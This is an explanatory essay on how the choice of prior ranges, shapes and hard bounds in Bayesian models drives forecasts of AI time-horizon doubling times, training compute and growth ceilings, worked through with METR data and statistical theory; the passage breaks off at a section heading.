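# How prior range choices affect forecasts of AI compute and capability growth

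## Priors, doubling times and final scale

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often extrapolate a quantity that grows exponentially, such as the computation used to train a system or the length of the tasks a system can complete. These forecasts depend mainly on the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double, and the final scale, which is the level at which growth stops or some capability of interest arrives. Forecasters don't know either number exactly, so they choose a range of possible values, spread probability over it, and revise the probabilities as data come in. The choice of range is a judgment, and it can determine the forecast before any data arrive.

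Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January 2026 forecast of the longest time horizon AI systems would reach by the end of that year. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. METR, a research non-profit where Cotra now works, measures it. In January, the best system's time horizon was about five hours. If the trend since 2019 of slightly under two doublings a year continued, the record would be somewhat below 20 hours at the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up, and forecast a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

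Going from 5 hours to 40 takes three doublings, so doing it within twelve months requires a doubling time of 4 months or less. A forecaster who considers every doubling time between 2 and 12 months equally likely would give that a 20% chance, because the stretch from 2 to 4 months is a fifth of the range. This happens to match Cotra's figure. If the same forecaster ruled out doubling times shorter than 5 months and changed nothing else, the chance of reaching 40 hours within twelve months would fall to zero.

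### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior is the set of probabilities a forecaster gives to the possible values before using the data. The likelihood is how probable the observed data are under each possible value. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each value, then rescales the products to add up to one. The result is the posterior.

In this example, the candidate doubling times are 3, 6 and 12 months, which predict 2, 1 and 0.5 doublings over six months. The measured growth over that period is 1.5 doublings, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5 doublings.

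| Doubling time | Prior | Predicted doublings | Relative likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 2 | 0.61 | 0.121 | 26% |
| 6 months | 50% | 1 | 0.61 | 0.303 | 65% |
| 12 months | 30% | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.041 | 9% |

The measurement is strong evidence against a doubling time of 12 months. It doesn't favour either 3 or 6 months, because it lies exactly halfway between their predictions. The odds stay at 2.5 to 1 in favour of 6 months, so the forecaster's preference for 6 months over 3 still comes entirely from the prior.

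### Shapes and bounds

In practice, forecasters spread probability over a continuous range, often using one of a few common distributions. A uniform prior gives equal probability to intervals of equal width, so the range from 2 to 3 months gets as much as the range from 11 to 12 months. A log-uniform prior gives equal probability to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, so 2 to 4 months gets as much as 4 to 8 months. With a lognormal prior, the logarithm of the unknown quantity follows a normal distribution. Forecasters usually specify it by choosing two percentiles, and its tails thin out in both directions without reaching zero. Forecasters can also truncate any of these priors by cutting off everything beyond chosen limits and scaling up what remains.

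Truncation is easy to overlook because it barely changes the middle of a forecast. A lognormal prior with 90% of its probability between 2 and 12 months gives a 35% chance of doublings faster than 4 months. Truncating it at 2 and 12 months changes that chance only to 34%. But truncation also removes the 5% probability the original prior gave to doubling times below 2 months, so if the true figure is 1.8 months, only the untruncated model could infer it from data.

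Evidence can overcome a soft bound, beyond which the prior is small, but not a hard bound, beyond which it is exactly zero. Suppose a forecaster gives a doubling time of 3 months a 1% chance and 6 months the other 99%. With the measurement error above, each half-year in which the quantity is measured to double twice is about 7.4 times as probable under the first value as under the second. If the errors are independent, three such half-years raise the 1% to 80%. A prior of zero would stay at zero whatever the measurements, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

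Soft bounds vary widely in how much probability they leave in the tail. If values beyond the bound have one chance in a million instead of one in a hundred, the same run of evidence takes seven half-years to bring them to even odds. For a forecast that looks two or three years ahead, a tail that thin is effectively a hard bound. Some hard bounds are harmless, such as requiring the doubling time of a growing quantity to be above zero, which is true by definition. Hard bounds are dangerous when they are based only on what somebody found plausible at the time.

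### Doubling time or growth rate

The 20% in the opening example depended on the bounds and, less visibly, on the forecaster's choice to spread probability evenly over doubling times. It would have been just as natural to spread it evenly over growth rates, measured in doublings per month. These are the inverse of doubling times, so the limits of 2 and 12 months become 1/2 and 1/12, and "faster than 4 months" becomes "more than 1/4". The chance of doubling faster than every 4 months is then (1/2 − 1/4) ÷ (1/2 − 1/12), or 60%.

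| Prior between 2 and 12 months | Chance of doublings faster than 4 months | Median doubling time | Median horizon after a year, from 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on doubling time | 20% | 7.0 months | 16 hours |
| Log-uniform | 39% | 4.9 months | 27 hours |
| Uniform on growth rate | 60% | 3.4 months | 57 hours |

All three rows have the same bounds, and a forecaster could describe any of the three priors as uninformative within them. The gap arises because taking a reciprocal stretches one end of the scale and compresses the other. Half of the range of growth rates from 1/12 to 1/2 doublings per month corresponds to doubling times between 2 and 3.4 months. A uniform prior on growth rate has a density over doubling times T proportional to 1/T², so it makes a doubling time near 2 months 36 times as probable as one near 12 months.

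The log-uniform prior does not have this problem. The logarithm of the growth rate is the logarithm of the doubling time with its sign reversed, so the answer is 39% in either unit. Lognormal priors also give the same answer in either unit, for the same reason. This is a decent argument for working with logarithms when there is no reason to prefer one unit, but it does not show that 39% is correct.

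Data reduce this kind of disagreement fairly well, because none of the three priors excludes anything that the others allow. But forecasters often care about a pace that may have changed recently, which leaves them with little relevant data.

The range chosen for a growth rate can also largely determine the result of a much more elaborate model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulates whether AI systems could speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating with no extra hardware or staff. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulated cases. The share is 0% among the fifth of cases with the slowest progress in efficiency (research output per unit of computation) and 85% among the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. A forecaster who included only the slowest fifth of the range could have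 run the same model and reported that sustained acceleration never happens.

### Training compute and final scale

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a system. A common approximation for a typical language model is six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some forecasters instead use effective compute, which counts a more efficient training method as if it were additional compute.

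For compute, the final scale is often the amount sufficient for some capability, and the uncertainty can span many orders of magnitude. Suppose a forecaster thinks the requirement lies between 10²⁵ and 10³⁵ FLOP. A uniform prior over that range would be unreasonable because it puts 90% of the probability between 10³⁴ and 10³⁵, and only one chance in 100,000 on everything below 10³⁰. A log-uniform prior gives each order of magnitude 10%, so it puts 50% below 10³⁰.

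The upper bound still matters. If the forecaster raises it to 10⁴⁰, the chance of a requirement below 10³⁰ drops to 33%, though nobody has learned anything about the values below 10³⁰. To turn this into dates, one needs the doubling time as well:

time to arrival = doubling time × log₂(final scale ÷ present level)

An order of magnitude is 3.3 doublings, so at 6 months per doubling it takes about 20 months. Raising the upper bound from 10³⁵ to 10⁴⁰ raises the median requirement from 10³⁰ to 10³²·⁵ and delays the median arrival date by about four years. This calculation assumes steady growth. If growth follows an S-shaped curve, it slows near the ceiling, and the last orders of magnitude take longer.

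### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon as a measure of capability. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Its January 2026 task set has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of these use an expert's value because usable human times were lacking.

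Each AI system then attempts every task, normally six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. To the successes and failures METR fits a logistic curve:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a human time t. α is higher for more capable systems, and β measures how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero, t = 2^(α/β). For example, a system with a 50% horizon of 5 hours and an illustrative β of 0.6 would succeed at 35% of 10-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be only about one hour.

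This curve is a function of task length for a single AI and is unrelated to S-shaped growth over time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it does not use release dates. METR uses those afterwards, when it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against release date. The slope of that line is a growth rate, and METR publishes its inverse, the doubling time.

| Published | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
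|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 (press report) | recent trend | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR's November update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), but the 3.6 months in the last row come from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal credits the news outlet The Information. The figure is second-hand and has no interval, so it deserves less weight than the others.

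The periods and tasks in the table change along with the date, so it can't be read as a record of steady acceleration. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set and 131 on the new one. The change lowered the estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5, from 2025, by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. However, METR's first report, published before the change, had already raised the possibility of a doubling every 3 to 5 months from 2024 on, based on six data points, according to *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

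The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the slope, namely stronger people attempting the harder tasks.

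A doubling of task length may not be the same step in difficulty everywhere on the trend line. Nguyen and Fithian estimate how hard each task is for AI systems and find that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who draws a prior range from the whole history is averaging over doublings of unequal difficulty.

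METR's own intervals can be too narrow to use as hard bounds on future doubling times. METR gives 162 to 223 days for the whole period since 2019 on the original tasks, and 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023 on the new tasks. The intervals can differ without contradiction because the first is for a long-run average and the second is for a recent pace. METR computes them by resampling tasks and runs, which makes no allowance for a change of pace. A forecaster who had adopted 162 to 223 days as hard bounds would have excluded all three of the shorter figures in the table. With a doubling time of 162 days, 5 hours grow to 24 in a year, so the highest value that forecaster could have allowed for the end of 2026 was Cotra's median.

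## What more data does to a doubling-time range that is too narrow

Suppose a quantity doubles every 4 months, but a forecaster's prior range for the doubling time is 5 to 9 months. If the prior rules out values outside that range, more data will push the estimate to 5 months and make the forecaster nearly certain of it. If the prior only treats those values as unlikely, the estimate will eventually reach 4 months. How long that takes depends mostly on the prior's tails and the noise in the measurements.

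Forecasters can easily choose a range that is too narrow. A range of 5 to 9 months includes the long-run doubling time of 6.4 months that METR found for AI time horizons, but it excludes the 4.3 months that METR found for the period since 2023. If the forecaster spreads probability evenly over the growth rates in the range, from 1/9 to 1/5 doublings a month, the median doubling time matches the long-run figure.

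### Cromwell's rule

Because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, no data can raise a probability of zero. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, therefore proposes a rule against zero probabilities. He suggests naming it after Oliver Cromwell, who advised the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. For a continuous quantity such as a growth rate, Cromwell's rule requires a prior density that is above zero everywhere. Lindley exempts matters that logic can settle, such as the millionth digit of π.

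Nobody can follow the rule completely, as one of Lindley's examples shows. Someone who is certain that a sequence of ones and zeros comes from a fair coin will still expect a one with probability 1/2 after seeing a hundred zeros. Allowing for a biased coin fixes that. But if the sequence instead alternates strictly between one and zero, the forecast for the next digit stays near 1/2, because the model still gives zero probability to any dependence between neighbouring digits. Each richer model allows for something the last one ruled out, but still rules out other possibilities. Lindley's practical advice is to work with a simple model that has probability near one, and to be prepared to abandon it when unexpected data arrive. A constant growth rate is a simplification of this kind, since it rules out any change in the pace.

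The statistician Radford Neal gives a reasonable defence of hard bounds in the comments on a blog post, *Computational and statistical issues with uniform interval priors* (2017). He argues that a uniform prior is correct for anyone who really believes that the value lies in the interval and is equally likely to be anywhere in it, and that problems arise only when people use priors they don't believe. A reply in the same thread describes scientists doing this when they say they expect a value between −5 and 5 and would be very surprised by 10, but then write down a prior that stops at 5. A forecaster who starts the range at 5 months because a doubling time of 4 months would be surprising does the same thing.

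Andrew Gelman, who runs the blog, recommends a normal prior in such cases unless the bound has a logical or physical basis. He adds that a bound can be wrong because of a fault elsewhere in the model. For example, raising a price should reduce sales, but if higher-priced products in the data also tend to be better, the estimated effect may be positive. The manual for Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, also generally advises against uniform priors, and the program can warn users who choose one.

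### What the measurements can show

In the example, the forecaster knows the starting level exactly and measures the quantity every 2 months. After t months, the measured growth in doublings is r × t plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one doubling, so a typical measurement is off by a factor of about two.

That is a realistic amount of noise for time horizons. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval spans 3.5 doublings. If the error were normal on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation would be about 0.9 doublings.

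If the starting level is known, the standard error of the growth rate is 1 ÷ √S, where S is the sum of the squared measurement times. Later measurements are more informative because the same error in the level changes the estimated rate less over a longer period. A measurement at month 24 carries 144 times as much information about the rate as one at month 2.

| Length of record | Measurements | S | Standard error of the rate |
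|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 364 | 0.052 |
| 2 years | 12 | 2,600 | 0.020 |
| 3 years | 18 | 8,436 | 0.011 |
| 4 years | 24 | 19,600 | 0.007 |

The true rate of 0.25 is 0.05 above the forecaster's upper bound of 0.2, which corresponds to a doubling every 5 months. After one year, that gap is about one standard error, so the measured trend would still be slower than the bound in 17% of possible histories. After two years, that share falls to about 0.5%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculations below assume that the errors cancel, so the data alone would give exactly 0.25.

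### Where the posterior settles

A model is misspecified when none of the values it permits matches the process that produced the data. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior of such a model still ends up inside a definite set of values, which Berk called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the model, the values the prior permits and the true distribution of the data.

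The carrier consists of the permitted values closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute this divergence for a candidate value, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under the true process than under the candidate, and average it over the data that the true process generates. In the example it comes to

S × (0.25 − r)² ÷ 2

which gets smaller as r approaches 0.25. Among the permitted rates it is smallest at 0.2, so the posterior settles at a doubling time of 5 months.

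By the same formula, the likelihood of a 5-month doubling time is 2.2 times that of a 6-month one after one year of data, about 320 times after two years, and about 8 × 10¹⁸ times after four. After four years, the data are also about 40 billion times as probable under the true doubling time of 4 months as under 5 months, but the posterior still gives 4 months zero probability because the prior did.

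The same thing happens if the forecaster uses a short list of values instead of a continuous range. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that the posterior concentrates on the closest value on the list, as long as every value starts with some probability. If the forecaster gives 20% each to doubling times of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 months, the probability of 5 months rises to 56% after one year and 99.7% after two.

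Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives conditions for the posterior to converge to a single point, and finds that the exponential family, which includes many standard models, meets them under mild assumptions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extend the result to models with infinitely many unknowns and work out how fast the posterior concentrates. They assume that the observations all come from the same distribution, which isn't true of a growing quantity. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, discuss a preliminary extension to independent observations with different distributions. The growth example doesn't need the general theorem, because its posterior follows directly from the formula for the divergence.

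Berk's carrier can contain more than one point, in which case the posterior may not converge. Suppose a forecaster allows only two growth rates, 0.2 and 0.3 doublings a month. Both are equally far from the true rate of 0.25, so neither gains on the other on average, but the odds between them drift as measurement errors accumulate. After four years, the forecaster would assign more than 95% probability to one of the two wrong rates in about 83% of possible histories, with chance determining which one.

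### Piling up at the bound

With a uniform prior on the growth rate, the posterior is a normal curve centred on 0.25 and truncated at 1/9 and 1/5. Only the lower tail falls inside this range. The density rises up to the upper bound, so the probability is concentrated near 1/5.

| Data | Median doubling time | Central 90% | Implied growth over two more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 months | 5.1 to 8.7 | 7- to 26-fold |
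| 1 year | 5.6 months | 5.0 to 7.6 | 9- to 27-fold |
| 2 years | 5.12 months | 5.01 to 5.49 | 21- to 28-fold |
| 3 years | 5.04 months | 5.00 to 5.17 | 25- to 28-fold |
| 4 years | 5.02 months | 5.00 to 5.07 | 27- to 28-fold |

The true growth over two more years is 64-fold, which is outside the interval in every row. The first year of data improves the median, but the resulting estimate of 5.6 months is well inside the range and looks like an ordinary result. Further data hardly changes the estimate and mainly makes the forecaster more confident.

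The interval also narrows unusually fast. Between the second and fourth years, the standard error of an unrestricted estimate falls by a factor of 2.7, but the 90% interval for the growth rate under the hard bound shrinks by a factor of about 6. Bochkina and Green (2012) explain this kind of behaviour in *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models*. Ordinarily the likelihood is flat at its peak, so the posterior is roughly normal and its width falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. When the likelihood is still sloping at a bound, the posterior decays exponentially away from the bound, and its width falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data.

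Bochkina and Green prove this for cases where the true value is exactly on the bound. In the growth example the true value is beyond the bound, but the likelihood also slopes at the bound, which has the same effect. The slope of the log-likelihood at 0.2 is 0.05 × S, so the posterior's average distance from the bound is roughly 1/(0.05 × S), or about 0.008 doublings a month after two years and 0.001 after four.

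Part of the apparent precision at a bound comes from the shape of the prior. In one example from Bochkina and Green, the true rate is zero, so every count in the data is zero. They compare two priors that allow the same values but differ in how steeply they rise towards zero. One gives a 95% interval about seven times narrower than the other, and that ratio stays the same however many zeros are observed.

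A bound can distort a posterior even when the true value is inside it. *Computational and statistical issues with uniform interval priors* shows this with a quantity whose posterior should be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Restricting it to values between −1 and 2 moves the mean to 0.23 and cuts the standard deviation to 0.73. A maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable, doesn't have this problem. In a small test on the Stan forum, *Interval constraints affect posterior means*, a lower bound left the maximum-likelihood estimate at 1.0 but raised the posterior mean from 1.0 to 1.3.

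More data can correct this kind of distortion. If the forecaster had allowed doubling times of 3.5 to 9 months, the median after one year would be 4.3 months, which is a little slow because the range excludes doubling times shorter than 3.5 months. After two years, the median would be 4.0 months.

### What the error costs

An error of one month in the doubling time compounds. If a quantity doubles every 4 months but is forecast to double every 5, the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.3 after two years (28-fold growth instead of 64-fold) and by a factor of 5.3 after four years (776-fold instead of 4,096-fold).

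Forecasts of dates are less affected. A thousandfold increase takes about 10 doublings, so it arrives after 40 months instead of the 50 the forecaster expects. The error is always a quarter of the true waiting time. That may not matter to someone who needs to know whether a level will be reached this decade, but someone planning for the capability of AI systems in a particular year could be badly wrong.

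The forecaster cannot detect this from their own calculations. Lindley mentions a theorem by the statistician A. P. Dawid that every Bayesian is calibrated with probability one, meaning, for example, that events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. But Lindley points out that this "probability one" is the Bayesian's own, so the forecaster who has ruled out 4 months still expects the 90% intervals in the table to contain the true value nine times out of ten.

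Lindley also observes that when one scientist gives zero probability to what another considers possible, no experiment can settle their disagreement. If the forecaster and a colleague with a wide uniform prior on the growth rate both used the same four years of measurements correctly, the colleague's 90% interval for the doubling time would be about 3.8 to 4.2 months, and the forecaster's would be 5.00 to 5.07 months.

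### Recovery with a soft prior

Now suppose the forecaster uses a normal prior on the growth rate, with 90% of its probability between the same limits of 1/9 and 1/5 doublings a month. The prior has a mean of 0.156 and a standard deviation of 0.027. It gives a 5% probability to doubling times shorter than 5 months, but only about a 1-in-4,200 probability to doubling times of 4 months or less.

With normal errors, the posterior is also normal. Its mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the rate the data alone would give, and the weight on the data is

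S ÷ (S + σ² ÷ τ²)

where σ is the noise in a measurement, here one doubling, and τ is the standard deviation of the prior. The ratio σ² ÷ τ² is about 1,370.

| Data | Weight on the data | Median doubling time | Central 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21% | 5.7 months | 4.7 to 7.4 |
| 2 years | 65% | 4.6 months | 4.1 to 5.2 |
| 3 years | 86% | 4.2 months | 3.9 to 4.5 |
| 4 years | 93% | 4.1 months | 3.9 to 4.3 |

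After one year, the soft prior gives a slightly worse median than the hard bound, 5.7 months against 5.6. A forecaster would see little reason to prefer the soft prior at that point, although its interval extends below 5 months. The difference shows in the second year, but even then the soft posterior is a little overconfident, since its 90% interval stops just short of the true value.

### What decides the speed of recovery

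In the weight formula, the prior's spread and the measurement noise matter only through their ratio, so halving the spread delays the estimate exactly as much as doubling the noise. Lengthening the record helps more than changing either by the same factor, because S grows roughly with the cube of the record's length when measurements are evenly spaced. Measuring twice as often over the same two years would only about double S.

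| Prior and data | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prior, as before | 5.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Noise of half a doubling | 4.9 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Half the prior spread | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Starting level unknown | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Double-exponential prior | 5.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Uniform on 5 to 9 months, with 1% held back | 5.6 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

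The figures are median doubling times in months. Halving the spread puts 90% of the prior's probability between 5.6 and 7.5 months. This prior has no hard bounds, yet after four years it still gives an estimate of 4.4 months.

Not knowing the starting level has about as large an effect, because the forecaster then has to estimate both the level and the slope from the same measurements. The standard error after two years is 0.042 instead of 0.020. Time horizons are closer to this case. ErnestScribbler estimates that if the human task times had a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people, all the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The noise may not fall as methods mature. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

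The shape of the prior's tails also affects how quickly new data corrects the estimate. A normal prior pulls the estimate towards its centre in proportion to the distance between them, so the pull is strongest when the prior is most wrong. A double-exponential prior, which has a sharp peak and fatter tails, pulls equally hard at any distance. If both priors have the same 90% range, the estimate corrects more slowly under the double-exponential prior in the first year, because of the peak, and faster afterwards.

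Fatter tails also have a drawback. According to the discussion under *Computational and statistical issues with uniform interval priors*, very fat-tailed priors, such as the Cauchy distribution, can strongly affect the result when the data contain little information. In a forecast based on a few months of data, such a tail could account for most of the probability of extreme growth.

The last row of the table follows Lindley's advice about simple models. The forecaster keeps the uniform prior on 5 to 9 months but gives it only 99% of the probability, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all growth rates from zero to one doubling every 2 months. This wider prior still has about 1% of the probability after one year, but 25% after two years and 99.9% after three. The median doubling time stays near 5 months for two years and then drops to 4.

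This prior overtakes the normal one in the third year because it gave doubling times of 4 months or less a 1 in 200 chance, while the normal prior gave them 1 in 4,200. If the true doubling time had been between 5 and 9 months, holding back 1% of the probability would have made almost no difference to the forecast.

The same reasoning applies to a bound on the level at which growth stops. But early measurements contain much less information about that level than about the doubling time, so even a soft prior on it can go uncorrected for years.

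### How estimated noise can hide the misfit

So far the forecaster has known that the noise is one doubling. In practice, forecasters often estimate the noise from the scatter of the measurements around the fitted line. If a hard bound keeps the line too shallow, the measurements drift away from it, and the model can fit that drift as extra noise.

With the line held at a doubling time of 5 months, the average gap between the line and the measurements grows by 0.05 doublings each month, reaching 1.2 doublings after two years and 2.4 after four. The best-fitting noise estimate rises from about 1.07 doublings after one year to 1.24 after two, 1.47 after three and 1.74 after four.

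A model with the noise fixed at one doubling would look plainly wrong by the fourth year, because its average squared error would be three times what it should be. When the model estimates the noise instead, the average squared error matches the estimate by construction, and the next measurement may not look surprising either. At month 50, this model forecasts about 10 doublings since the start, with a 90% range of roughly 7.1 to 12.9, which includes the true figure of 12.5. With the noise fixed at one doubling, the range would have ended near 11.6. Long forecasts still miss despite the wider range, because the gap between the forecast and the true figure keeps growing. At month 96, the true figure is 24 doublings, and the range from the model that estimates the noise ends at about 22.

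Estimating the noise also weakens the evidence that could correct a soft prior. When the noise is known, four years of data are about 40 billion times as probable under a 4-month doubling time as under a 5-month one. When the noise is fitted separately for each doubling time, the ratio falls to about 630,000, which is still overwhelming. After two years, the ratio is only 26 with known noise and 13 with fitted noise. With the normal prior, the best-fitting combination of growth rate and noise after two years has a doubling time of about 4.7 months, compared with 4.6 when the noise is known.

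An outside estimate of the measurement error can reveal that the range is too narrow. A fitted noise of 1.74 doublings is almost twice what METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies. But AI systems released at about the same time also differ in capability, which adds to the scatter from measurement error, so the fitted noise can be large even when the range is not too narrow. The order of the errors is stronger evidence. In the fourth year of the example, nearly every measurement lies above the fitted line, which random scatter would almost never produce. Formal tests for a range that is too narrow can use this pattern.

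## Why early growth says little about the final scale

A forecaster can know the growth rate almost exactly and still have no evidence about the ceiling (the level at which growth stops), except that growth hasn't reached it yet.

### The logistic curve

The usual model of growth that levels off is the logistic curve. Verhulst published it in 1838 and Reed and Pearl rediscovered it in 1927, as Atanga, Boone and colleagues recount in *Optimal Sampling Regimes for Estimating Population Dynamics* (2021). If N is the present level, r the growth rate and K the ceiling, then

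dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

While N is small compared with K, the bracket is close to one and growth is exponential. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The rate r is now a continuous one, equal to 0.69 divided by the initial doubling time, so a doubling time of 4 months means an r of 0.17 per month. Starting from a level N₀, the solution is

N(t) = K N₀ ÷ (N₀ + (K − N₀)e^(−rt))

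This is an S-shaped curve. It is steepest at the inflection point, where N is half of K.

To see how far the curve falls below exponential growth, take the reciprocal of both sides:

1/N = 1/K + (1/N₀ − 1/K)e^(−rt)

The last term is the reciprocal of an exponential that grows at rate r. Call that exponential E, so that 1/N = 1/K + 1/E. Early on, E is much smaller than K, the 1/K term is negligible, and N and E are practically equal. Multiplying through by N and rearranging gives the gap between them:

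E/N = 1 ÷ (1 − N/K)

| Level reached, as a share of the ceiling | Exponential ÷ logistic | Gap in doublings | Measurements needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.015 | 19,000 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.15 | 173 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 0.42 | 23 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.3 | 1 |

At a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic curve is below the exponential by a factor of only 1.11. Even at half the ceiling, the factor is two, which is the typical error of a single measurement in the doubling-time example. The last column shows how many measurements at that level a forecaster would have to average for the gap to equal two standard errors, assuming the same noise and exact knowledge of the exponential.

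Real forecasters use the whole record, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose a quantity doubles every 4 months at first and reaches half its ceiling after four years. The forecaster takes the same measurements as in the doubling-time example, again with errors that cancel. The next table gives the likelihood of the true curve divided by the likelihood of growth with no ceiling.

| Time | Share of the ceiling | Growth rate known | Growth rate estimated |
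|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year before the inflection point | 11% | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 6 months before | 26% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| At the inflection point | 50% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 months after | 74% | 170 | 7 |
| 1 year after | 89% | 16 million | 380 |

At the inflection point, four years of data favour the true ceiling over no ceiling by 3.2 to 1. If the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1, because an exponential with a doubling time of 4.14 months fits nearly as well. Almost all of the evidence for a ceiling comes from the year after the inflection point.

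*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) reports that, for S-shaped curves in general, early data are informative about the growth rate but nearly useless for estimating the ceiling, and that the reverse holds after the inflection point. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability, which helps explain this pattern. A quantity is structurally identifiable if unlimited noise-free data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the available data determine it well enough. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable, since three perfect measurements are enough to calculate it, but it isn't practically identifiable from noisy early data.

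### The posterior above the present level

Early data mainly rule out low ceilings. The ceiling can't be below the level growth has already reached, and it is unlikely to be just above that level, because growth would already have slowed. But the data would look nearly the same under any ceiling far above the present level, so the likelihood is almost flat across that range. Multiplying a prior by a flat likelihood doesn't change the prior's shape, so the posterior is roughly the prior with its lower part cut off.

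Suppose training compute has grown to 10²⁷ FLOP with no sign of slowing. That is about twice the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Suppose also that the forecaster has a log-uniform prior on the ceiling and, for simplicity, that the likelihood is zero below 10²⁷ FLOP and flat above it.

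| Upper bound of the prior | Median ceiling | Chance of a ceiling above 10³⁰ | Time until growth reaches half of the median ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 10²⁸ | 0% | 1.4 years |
| 10³¹ | 10²⁹ | 25% | 2.9 years |
| 10³⁵ | 10³¹ | 63% | 5.7 years |

The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. All three forecasters have the same data and agree about the growth rate. Their median ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand only because they chose different upper bounds. The lower bound has no effect once growth has passed it.

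Continued exponential growth makes a low upper bound look more informative than it is. With an upper bound of 10²⁹, the median ceiling is ten times the current level when that level is 10²⁷, but only 3.2 times when it reaches 10²⁸. The predicted slowdown therefore seems increasingly close, even though no measurement has shown any slowing.

Simulations can hide this dependence if the prior happens to be centred on the true ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy measurements from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, all before the inflection point. They used a uniform prior from 0 to 2 for the ceiling and repeated the exercise 500 times. The estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, and they conclude that knowing the growth rate helps. But the prior is centred on 1, so someone with no data would also have estimated 1. The last measurement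 was taken when the curve had reached about 0.27. If the data had ruled out ceilings below that level but not distinguished between those above it, the estimate would have averaged 1.13 whatever the true ceiling was. Atanga and colleagues likewise test their sampling schedules with a prior centred on 2,000, which is the true ceiling in every simulation.

### Removing the upper bound

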